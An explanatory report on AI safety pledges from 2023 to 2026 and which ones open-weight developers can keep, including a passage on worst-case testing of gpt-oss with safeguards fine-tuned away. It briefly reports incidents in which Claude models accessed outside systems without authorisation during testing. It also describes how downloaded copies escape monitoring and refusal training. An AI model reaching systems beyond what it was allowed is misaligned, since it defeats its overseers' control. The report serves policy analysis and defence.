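# AI safety pledges and open-weight models: which promises a developer can keep after publishing the weights

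## Open weights and the pledges developers have signed

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test their models, keep risks below stated limits, mark generated images and audio, and monitor what they deploy. Many of them also publish models that anyone can download. A developer can test a model before publishing it, but it cannot monitor, restrict or withdraw a copy running on someone else's computer. How useful a promise is for a published model therefore depends on whether the developer has to act on it before or after the download.

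A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the output is close to what the trainers want. The software for running the model is mostly standard and free, so anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model or change it. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion weights, about 42 billion of which are active at each step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two high-end Apple desktop computers are enough to run it.

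A developer can instead host a model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own interface, Anthropic sells API access to Claude 4, and OpenAI also lets customers retrain GPT-5 through an API while keeping the weights. With Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, users download the weights themselves. People often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most of their developers withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. A company can offer both hosted and open-weight models, as Meta does by publishing Muse Spark Open while keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson,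 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

### What a host controls, and what is left after a download

A developer that hosts its model stands between the model and every user, and this position gives it six powers:

- It can log requests and replies, and go back through the logs when it suspects abuse.
- It can filter inputs and outputs, using separate programs that block or alter what they recognise as harmful.
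- It can limit how many requests a customer sends, which slows down anyone trying to automate an attack.
- It can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules.
- It can update the model or its filters for all users at once.
- It can switch the model off.

These powers do not stop every attack. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a leading model violate its developer's policies. But a host can respond to an attack once it notices it.

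*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that a developer loses every such power over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. This is true of all six powers, though a small part of some of them remains.

When someone runs the downloaded weights themselves, the developer can't log their prompts because it never receives them. The download doesn't include the filters, which run beside the model on the host's servers, and the new owner can install others or none. Only the owner's hardware limits the rate of use, and there is no account for the developer to close. If the developer wrote a licence, it may be able to sue someone who breaks it, but it first has to discover the breach and identify who is responsible. Even then, it has no means of stopping the program.

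After publishing the weights, a developer has only weaker ways to update a model or switch it off. It can release a corrected version, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and someone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to. It can also take down its download page, and platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can remove the copies they hold. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to casual misuse, but they do little to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded again.

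A developer loses these powers separately for each copy of the model that someone else runs, and many people who use an open-weight model never download it. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven outside platforms, including Groq and Together AI, offered it through their APIs. A company that runs the model on its own servers has all six powers over its customers, but Meta has none of them over those customers. A customer turned away by one host can try another or buy the hardware to run the model.

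### Fine-tuning, refusal training and derivatives

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples, and it costs very little compared with the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its house style. Developers that publish their weights encourage fine-tuning, and Meta's announcement recommends a tool for it. Some hosts offer fine-tuning too, and researchers have used one such service to remove a hosted model's protections. Toh and Jain argue that a host, unlike a developer that has published its weights, can detect the attempt and cut off the customer.

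Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effect is stored in the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it, which is not true of a separate filter. This makes it the most obvious safeguard for a developer releasing open weights, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. But fine-tuning can undo this training, and Toh and Jain put the cost at a few hundred dollars of computing.

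A derivative is a modified copy of an open-weight model, and whoever makes one often publishes it too. People make derivatives by fine-tuning a model, merging it with others, or quantizing it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Public repositories hold millions of models, and Toh and Jain write that a substantial share of them descend from relatively few base releases. People also make derivatives of derivatives, and with each generation it gets harder to say who is responsible for what. The original developer tested the original model, but nobody has to test its derivatives.

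### Why developers publish weights

The case for open weights is strong, and even people who want to restrict them accept most of it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so universities, small companies and most countries can realistically only build on someone else's weights or rent access from a few large firms. With the weights, they can adapt a model to a minority language that no big developer serves well, or to a narrow job such as medical note-taking. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to a third party, which also means the developer can't log its use. Outside researchers can reproduce results and look for flaws without asking permission, so someone is more likely to find them, though Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable systems,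 also count less dependence on a few providers and a wider spread of economic value among the benefits. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may well outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

The first joint pledge came from the White House in July 2023. Seven companies signed it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains eight commitments, including adversarial testing, public reporting and marking AI-generated images and sound. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional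 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They included Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates most of the White House list. It also commits signatories to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those levels. The sixteen original signatories included Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, then the only frontier developer from China to sign, according to Carnegie Endowment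 (2025). Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

Each Seoul signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company measures severe risks and what it does as they grow. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, nine set thresholds of dangerous capability, and nine name conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

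A developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. METR lists Meta's as the *Frontier AI Framework*, but by October 2026 Meta was judging Muse Spark Open against a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The Seoul text allows such changes if the company explains them publicly. The vagueness of some frameworks may be a bigger problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would have scored 54%, three times the median.

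On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the latest pledge, a two-page document, at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"; other coverage calls it an accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers for AI. It followed a series of incidents in which models being tested had reached outside systems. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the document calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment; an internal team checks that the monitoring works; an outside auditor checks it again; and a board committee oversees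 all of this. Sixteen days after signing, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

All of these pledges are voluntary, and none carries a penalty of its own. Trump called the 2026 document "morally binding", but Duball found no announced mechanism to enforce it. The law has begun to require frameworks in some places. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. A company that breaks its word elsewhere in the United States, or breaks a joint pledge anywhere, mostly risks its reputation.

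### Signatories that publish weights

Of the six companies that signed in 2026, all but Anthropic have published weights, as have many earlier signatories. The table lists the main ones, with a model or model family for each. The last column follows the December 2025 version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Developer | Joint pledges signed | Open-weight models | Safety framework |
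|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 | Muse Spark Open (October 2026), Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Yes |
| OpenAI | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | Yes |
| Google | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 | Gemma family | Yes |
| Nvidia | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 | Nemotron family | Yes |
| xAI | Seoul, White House 2026 | Older Grok models | Yes |
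| Microsoft | White House 2023, Seoul | Phi family | Yes |
| Cohere | White House 2023, Seoul | Command family | Yes |
| IBM | White House 2023, Seoul | Granite family | Summary of existing practices only |
| Mistral AI | Seoul | Mistral family | No |
| Zhipu | Seoul | GLM family | No |
| MiniMax | Seoul | MiniMax family | No |
| 01.AI | Seoul | Yi family | No |
| TII | Seoul | Falcon family | No |
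| Stability AI | White House 2023 | Stable Diffusion family | Did not sign at Seoul |

Open weights matter more to some of these companies than to others. They are a sideline for OpenAI, whose gpt-oss models were its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019, but Mistral and Zhipu built much of their reputation on them. The companies that have fallen behind on Seoul's main request, to publish a framework, are mostly in this second group. Of the six signatories that METR listed as having published none, five release open weights, and the sixth is Inflection. METR's list doesn't include reasons. A small company may lack the staff, but a framework is also harder to write for a developer that gives up most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights.

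Two of the most important developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Alibaba, appear on none of the lists of signatories. DeepSeek's R1 matched a leading OpenAI model on several benchmarks in January 2025, and that August an Alibaba Qwen model was the top-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used public ranking. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and name these two Chinese developers first among those who narrowed the gap.

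## What the pledge texts ask for, clause by clause

Signatories that publish the weights of models they have trained have made promises about models they no longer fully control. Whether they can keep a promise depends on the clause. They cannot perform a duty that requires control over copies in other people's hands. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same distinction. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model.

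The criterion concerns only control, so some duties meet it even though they sound as if they shouldn't. A developer can still test a model a year after publishing it, because it has kept a copy. Outsiders can test it too. AISI, for example, tested open-weight models from two Chinese companies without using either company's own service. The developer can therefore keep a promise to continue testing, but not a promise to fix every copy when the tests find a problem.

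A developer that publishes a model's weights can still fully meet a duty that requires no control over anyone's copy, such as paying outsiders who report flaws. It can meet some duties once, before release, while it still holds every copy. If it also hosts the model, it can monitor and restrict only the people who use it on its own servers. It cannot meet a duty to keep every copy safe.

### The White House commitments of 2023

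The most laborious of the companies' eight commitments apply when they release a model. In commitment 1 of the White House text, the companies promise to red-team all major public releases within scope. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Priority areas include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. In commitment 6, the companies promise to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing. A developer of an open-weight model can finish both the testing and the report before uploading the weights.

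Commitment 6 is the closest the companies came to limiting how their models are used. It requires their reports to cover "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", so a company must state which uses it considers inappropriate but doesn't have to prevent them.

In Commitment 3, the companies promise to guard model weights against hackers and disloyal staff, but only weights that are "proprietary and unreleased". A company must restrict access to employees who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". A company that decides to publish its weights does not break this commitment, because the release is sanctioned and the weights are no longer unreleased. The word "unsanctioned" suggests that the drafters expected some releases to be deliberate.

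Under commitment 4, companies offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Publishing the weights makes weaknesses easier to find. But the companies promised only to encourage discovery and reporting, not to make repairs, which the developer of an open-weight model can't complete.

A developer can also keep its promise to share information with governments and other companies (commitment 2) after publishing the weights, because joining a forum doesn't require control over anyone's copy. But it will probably have less to share. The companies agreed to share information about attempts to get around safeguards, among other things, and a developer that has published its weights can directly observe those attempts only on its own servers. Commitments 7 and 8, to study societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, don't depend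 on who holds the weights.

Commitment 5 is harder to keep for a developer that publishes its weights. The companies promise "robust" ways of marking audio and images that their publicly available systems generate, plus a tool for checking whether an item came from their system. Anyone who runs a downloaded generator can switch the marking off, so the company can guarantee the mark only for output from its own hosted copy. The commitment doesn't cover text, so it doesn't affect a language model that produces no images or audio.

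Of the eight commitments, only marking is hard to keep for downloaded copies. The companies promised a lot of work around release but very little afterwards.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Signatories affirm the same eight practices in shorter form in the preamble to the Seoul text, and the results are mostly the same. The two small differences are that they no longer tie red-teaming to public releases, and that the clause on marking audio and images omits the word "robust" and any mention of watermarks. A developer who releases a model with a weak marking system can therefore argue compliance slightly more easily under Seoul. The preamble keeps the phrase about "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and paragraph III again limits security controls to unreleased weights, so publishing the weights doesn't break any security clause here either.

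The eight numbered paragraphs are new, and most of them require a company to write something down or organise itself. In the copy kept by AGORA, signatories agree to:

- set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess whether a model has crossed them (II);
- articulate how they will keep risks within the thresholds (III);
- assign roles and resources for all this (VI);
- tell the public how they are carrying it out, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree (VII);
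- explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play (VIII).

A developer that publishes its weights can do all of these things. In Paragraph IV, developers promise not to deploy a model unless its residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, stays below the thresholds. A developer can make that decision before release, while it still holds every copy.

Paragraphs I and V also apply after release. In paragraph I, signatories agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying" a model. The word "including" implies that assessment continues afterwards, and a developer can do this by retesting its own copy. Signatories said that assessments should consider how well safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse. For a downloadable model, the most foreseeable misuse is that somebody removes the safeguards, which a test of the intact model alone would miss.

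Paragraph V is the most difficult clause in either of the early texts. Signatories agree to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four paragraphs, which should include monitoring whether safeguards are adequate and identifying additional ones "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". On a narrow reading, the company only has to make that investment and identify new safeguards. An open releaser could record that its published model needs a new safeguard and build it into its next model. On a wider reading, the company must keep the published model's risk below the thresholds, which would mean installing the safeguard in every copy.

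The wider reading fits the wording better. A company that identifies a safeguard it can't install hasn't "ensured" anything about the model already in circulation, and "remain" makes little sense if the obligation ends on release day. But the drafters wrote "identify" rather than "apply", and a company that preferred the narrow reading could cite that choice.

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text mentions open-weight models or rollback, meaning the replacement of a deployed model with an earlier or corrected version for all its users. Neither requires limits on use, such as closing an abuser's account. No clause states that a signatory must be able to recall its models, so anyone who argues that signatories have promised this has to derive the duty from general phrases, mainly the one in paragraph V.

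### The Joint Commitment of 2026

The document that six companies signed with President Trump is much shorter. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact, and Mascellino also mentions a page of signatures. Yet its four layers of control extend further beyond a model's release than the eight commitments of 2023.

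Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the pledge, in whose first layer companies agree to internal controls that monitor their models "during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A developer that publishes its weights can monitor the model during training and on its own servers, but not on anyone else's.

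The companies also agree to ensure that "their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If a copy of Muse Spark Open on a stranger's computer still counts as one of Meta's models, Meta can't keep this promise, because the stranger can retrain the copy, connect it to hacking tools and run it.

The clause can reasonably be read more narrowly, as being about accidents in the companies' own operations, and an open releaser can comply with that version. Mascellino connects the language to the incidents during the companies' own testing, including four in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation. The controls are "internal", and a criminal who directs a model to break into a bank intends it to do so, so the break-in is not an accident. However, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports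 that the four layers are supposed to give the public, as well as the companies and their customers, confidence that the technology is operating as intended. That supports a broader reading, because the public has little reason to care whose server an attack came from.

In the other three layers, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the company's controls. They can do this whether or not the company publishes weights, but they would find almost no controls on downloaded copies. The internal team must also make sure that "any issues are remediated", and the board committee has a similar job. If the issue is a flaw in published weights, the company can remedy it only for people who switch to a corrected version.

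The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The phrase "their models" is vague, which does little harm in a voluntary document, but a legislator who copied it into a statute would have to decide whether it covers downloaded copies.

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed a newer joint pledge than the September document, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the principles and describes the approach as "human-centred".

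### The companies' own frameworks

Safety frameworks are more specific, and each company chose its own wording. METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks it studied. A developer that releases weights can still meet most of them. It can define thresholds of dangerous capability, draw out a model's full abilities when testing it (seven frameworks), schedule tests before and after deployment (nine), arrange internal or external oversight (twelve) and update the framework (twelve). Eight companies name conditions for halting development. METR describes the conditions for halting deployment as applying to deployment *plans*, which a developer can halt until it publishes the weights.

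Eleven frameworks cover security of the weights, and here, unlike in the joint pledges, the promise of security counts against publication, at least for models above the relevant threshold. The frameworks call for stronger security as models become more dangerous, so that increasingly skilled thieves can't get the weights. A company that had concluded that a model needed this protection would defeat the purpose by publishing them. This holds even though METR defines security as preventing access by "unauthorized actors", and a developer that publishes its weights has in a sense authorised everybody.

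METR divides safeguards for deployed models into controls on access and measures built into the model. People who run downloaded weights are not subject to the access controls and can try to remove the built-in measures.

In an online discussion of Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, a reader worried that open projects would copy it without allowing for the extra risk of public weights. An Anthropic employee replied that meeting "our ASL-2 deployment commitments" with widely available weights was "presently beyond the state of the art". ASL-2 was the tier for Anthropic's models at the time, so these commitments were more basic than those reserved for more dangerous systems. The employee gave two examples: enforcing the company's acceptable use policy, and filtering the data and checking the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. To do either, a company has to know who is using or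 retraining the model and be able to refuse them.

This was one employee's opinion, and Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, so the company had little to lose from the admission. The employee also said they would welcome a project that could uphold such commitments with public weights. Nothing in AISI's 2026 account of which safeguards require control over access suggests that anyone had done so by then.

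The table sorts the duties by what a developer that publishes its weights can do about them. Arabic numerals refer to the White House commitments and Roman numerals to the Seoul paragraphs. The table uses the wider readings of paragraph V and of "their models".

| An open releaser… | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Joint Commitment 2026 | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can meet it in full | Information sharing (2); security of unreleased weights (3); rewards for reporting flaws (4); research on societal risks (7); socially useful AI (8) | The same five practices in the preamble; risk assessment (I); thresholds (II); plans for safeguards (III); governance (VI); transparency (VII); role of outsiders (VIII) | Outside audit; reports to a board committee; regular meetings on standards | Thresholds; tests of the original model, including later ones; oversight; updates to the framework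 |
| can meet it once, before release | Red-teaming (1); public report on each model (6) | The same two practices in the preamble; no deployment above the thresholds (IV) | Monitoring during training | Halting development or deployment plans; weight security, until publication |
| can meet it only for its own hosted copy | Marking audio and images (5) | The same practice in the preamble | Monitoring during deployment, and internal checks that it works | Monitoring, filters, account bans and enforcement of use policies |
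| cannot meet it | None | Ensuring that a released model's risks remain below the thresholds (V) | Ensuring that no copy hacks other systems; remedying flaws in every copy | Checks on every fine-tuned version, where promised |

### Which models count as frontier models

Many of these duties may not apply to a given open-weight model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, call the explicit focus on frontier models a notable feature of the White House commitments. Where those commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The Seoul text covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only generates images would probably fall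 outside this definition, even though the preamble includes a clause on marking images.

"Current" in the White House text could mean July 2023 or the day someone reads it. If the companies meant 2023, the text covers any model better than GPT-4, including every leading open-weight model of 2026. If they meant the later date, it covers a new model only when that model beats everything already released. The Seoul definition lists no example models, so the second interpretation is more natural there.

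The moving interpretation depends on how far open-weight models trail the leaders. In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of this lag for hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on these networks, a gap of just under seven months. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. From both comparisons, it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January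 and September 2025.

The estimate is little help in comparing open models with the very best closed ones, because AISI saw an unusually large jump in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and doesn't know whether open models will repeat it. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That gap is large, though it doesn't convert neatly into months.

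Taken literally, a pledge that covers only models matching the current frontier would exempt most open releases. Zhipu signed at Seoul, but it could say that the commitments never applied to GLM-5.2 because it did not match the most advanced models of June 2026. Opus 4.6 had roughly the same hacking skills in February, when they were at or near the frontier, and Anthropic kept its weights on its own servers. The pledge would have stopped covering those skills at about the time a model that had them could be downloaded.

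This is partly reasonable. Defenders have had several months to use the stronger closed models to find and repair weaknesses, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time, though it also calls it short. But a model can do just as much for an attacker when a better one exists elsewhere.

AISI's numbers can't show that any particular model is out of scope, either. They cover hacking, whereas both pledges refer to capabilities in general, and an open model could trail in one field and lead in another. Companies also don't always use the exemption they might claim. Meta judged Muse Spark Open against its safety framework even though the model isn't Meta's best. Some thresholds in the frameworks stay the same when a rival releases a stronger model. For example, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021.

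### Keeping a promise by not publishing

One might object that a company can meet any of these duties, because it can always withhold its weights. The signatories at Seoul agreed that in extreme cases they would not deploy a model at all. A company that publishes a model and then can't reduce the risk is responsible for that, just as someone who promises to return a borrowed car and then gives it away is responsible for being unable to return it.

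This is correct about blame. The test is for working out what a company can still do after it publishes the weights, not for excusing anyone. A company that wants to keep all its options can use the result as a reason not to publish.

As an interpretation of the pledges, though, the objection goes too far. It would mean that everyone who accepted paragraph V promised never to publish a frontier model's weights, yet Meta, Mistral and TII all signed, and publishing weights is a large part of what they do. Drafters who wanted a ban could have written one, and they would have had no reason to limit the security clauses to unreleased weights.

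Paragraph V asks for further safeguards only "as needed", and none are needed if a model's risks stay below the threshold even after users strip out its safeguards and build better tools around it. A developer that publishes the weights can therefore honour paragraph V if it forecasts those risks correctly at the time of release. If the forecast is wrong, a host can still add a filter or withdraw the model, but an open releaser can't, so it needs a larger margin of safety.

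### What "deploy" means

A company could also argue that it deploys an open-weight model only once, when it uploads the weights. Its deployment duties would then end that day, and it could meet almost all of them. If deployment instead covers the whole time people use the model, the duties last as long as anyone runs a copy.

The pledges use "deployment" inconsistently, sometimes for an event and sometimes for an ongoing activity. The White House commitments mostly avoid the ambiguity by referring to "public releases", which are events. OpenAI's framework also treats deployment as an event when it states that the company will not deploy certain models until it has sufficiently reduced their risks, and METR's summary of the frameworks does the same when it refers to tests "after deployment". But in the Joint Commitment, the companies promise monitoring *during* deployment, which only makes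 sense if deployment continues over time.

Signatories of the Seoul text agree to assess a model "before deploying" it, as though deployment were a single act. The heading above the first five paragraphs says that companies will manage risks "when developing and deploying" their models, and a developer could take this to mean that those paragraphs stop applying once it uploads the weights. But the signatories also promised to assess risks across the lifecycle and to ensure that those risks "remain" below the thresholds. Paragraph V doesn't contain the word "deploy", so redefining that word does little to narrow the paragraph's scope.

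A third possible reading is that a company deploys a model wherever it makes the model available itself. When Groq offers Muse Spark Open through its API, Groq is deploying the model, not Meta. This is close to how people ordinarily use the word, and it gives Meta duties it can carry out, which are to monitor any service it runs and to stop offering the download if the risk proves too high. It also leaves a large gap, because Groq did not sign the Joint Commitment and a person running the model at home has not signed any pledge.

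The meaning of "deploy" matters most for paragraph IV, under which signatories "further develop and deploy" a model only if its residual risk stays below the thresholds. Suppose a published model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. If deployment is a single act, the developer kept its promise on the day of the upload and has no further obligation. If deployment is the whole period of use, the developer can't comply while other people's copies are running. If it covers only what the developer itself offers, the developer could comply by taking down the download page and closing its own service, but anyone who already had the weights could keep using them.

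## Testing and reporting before release

The meaning of "deploy" matters least for testing and reporting, because a developer can finish both while it still holds every copy of the model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main ways of testing for dangerous abilities: automated question sets, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task when a model helps them. All three work just as well on a model whose weights will be public, and external red-teaming may be easier to arrange. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Zhipu (now Z.AI), argues that auditors of an open-weight model need access to its weights and internal states. A company that sells access to a hosted model has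 commercial reasons to refuse, whereas a developer about to publish the weights has less to protect. A leak would still matter if bad test results led the developer not to publish.

Rewards for reported flaws also work after publication, though the developer will mostly use what people find to improve its next model.

A developer that publishes its weights can do everything before release that a developer hosting its model can, but it has to test more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI planned to release scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had modified to comply and trained further in biology beat human experts, who scored about 20%. The first score would be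 a reasonable guide to what most users could get out of a hosted model, but the second is the better guide to the danger of a downloadable one.

### How worst-case testing works

In worst-case testing, a developer modifies a copy of its model to show the most harm it could do in hostile hands, then tests that copy and keeps it private. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests give only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, and that tests of a modified version come closer to the upper limit.

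The developer first has to decide which attacker to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers with modest hardware, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for amateurs to download, so even a developer worried about amateurs should imitate the strongest attacker who would plausibly make the effort.

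Zhang finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. He wants them to specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before it starts. Time is especially important with open weights because an attacker who has the file can keep working on it for years.

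The developer then needs baselines, because a score on a biology test means little alone. It can estimate marginal risk, the risk its release would add, by running the same tests on existing open-weight models. It also needs a fixed level of danger to compare against, usually a threshold in its safety framework, because a model can be too dangerous to publish even if it is only slightly better than the last one.

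If the modified version stays below the threshold and adds little to what attackers already have, the developer has a case for publishing. Otherwise, the framework should require the developer to strengthen the safeguards or not to release the model.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI did one of the most thorough published tests of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused a request, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, another risk that OpenAI's framework tracks, because the model was far from the dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

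The fixed level was "High" in OpenAI's framework, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its hosted models, to be below High, so if the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. To estimate marginal risk, the researchers compared it with three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

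The table gives the biology results for the modified gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on the tests in the last row.

| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
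| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Reasons why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four SecureBio tests | Pathogens, virology and other laboratory biology | About equal on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

Extra training improved the model's hacking ability much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions and then tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.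 A well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

Before OpenAI published the weights, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also concludes that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the modified gpt-oss.

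The case for release was stronger in hacking than in biology. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three open-weight rivals even before OpenAI modified it. The test covers procedures that specialists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody can look up online, so a model can't have memorised the answers. It is probably the closest of OpenAI's own tests to real laboratory work, and the one where the release added most to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability. However, they gave the rival models no extra training, so the comparison probably overstates the advance. Even the modified model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

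The researchers list other reasons for caution. Their training data was small and had gaps, they used only basic tools, and some results were uncertain by several percentage points. Most of the biology tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would also need, so their scores are only indirect evidence of how much the model would help with a weapon.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

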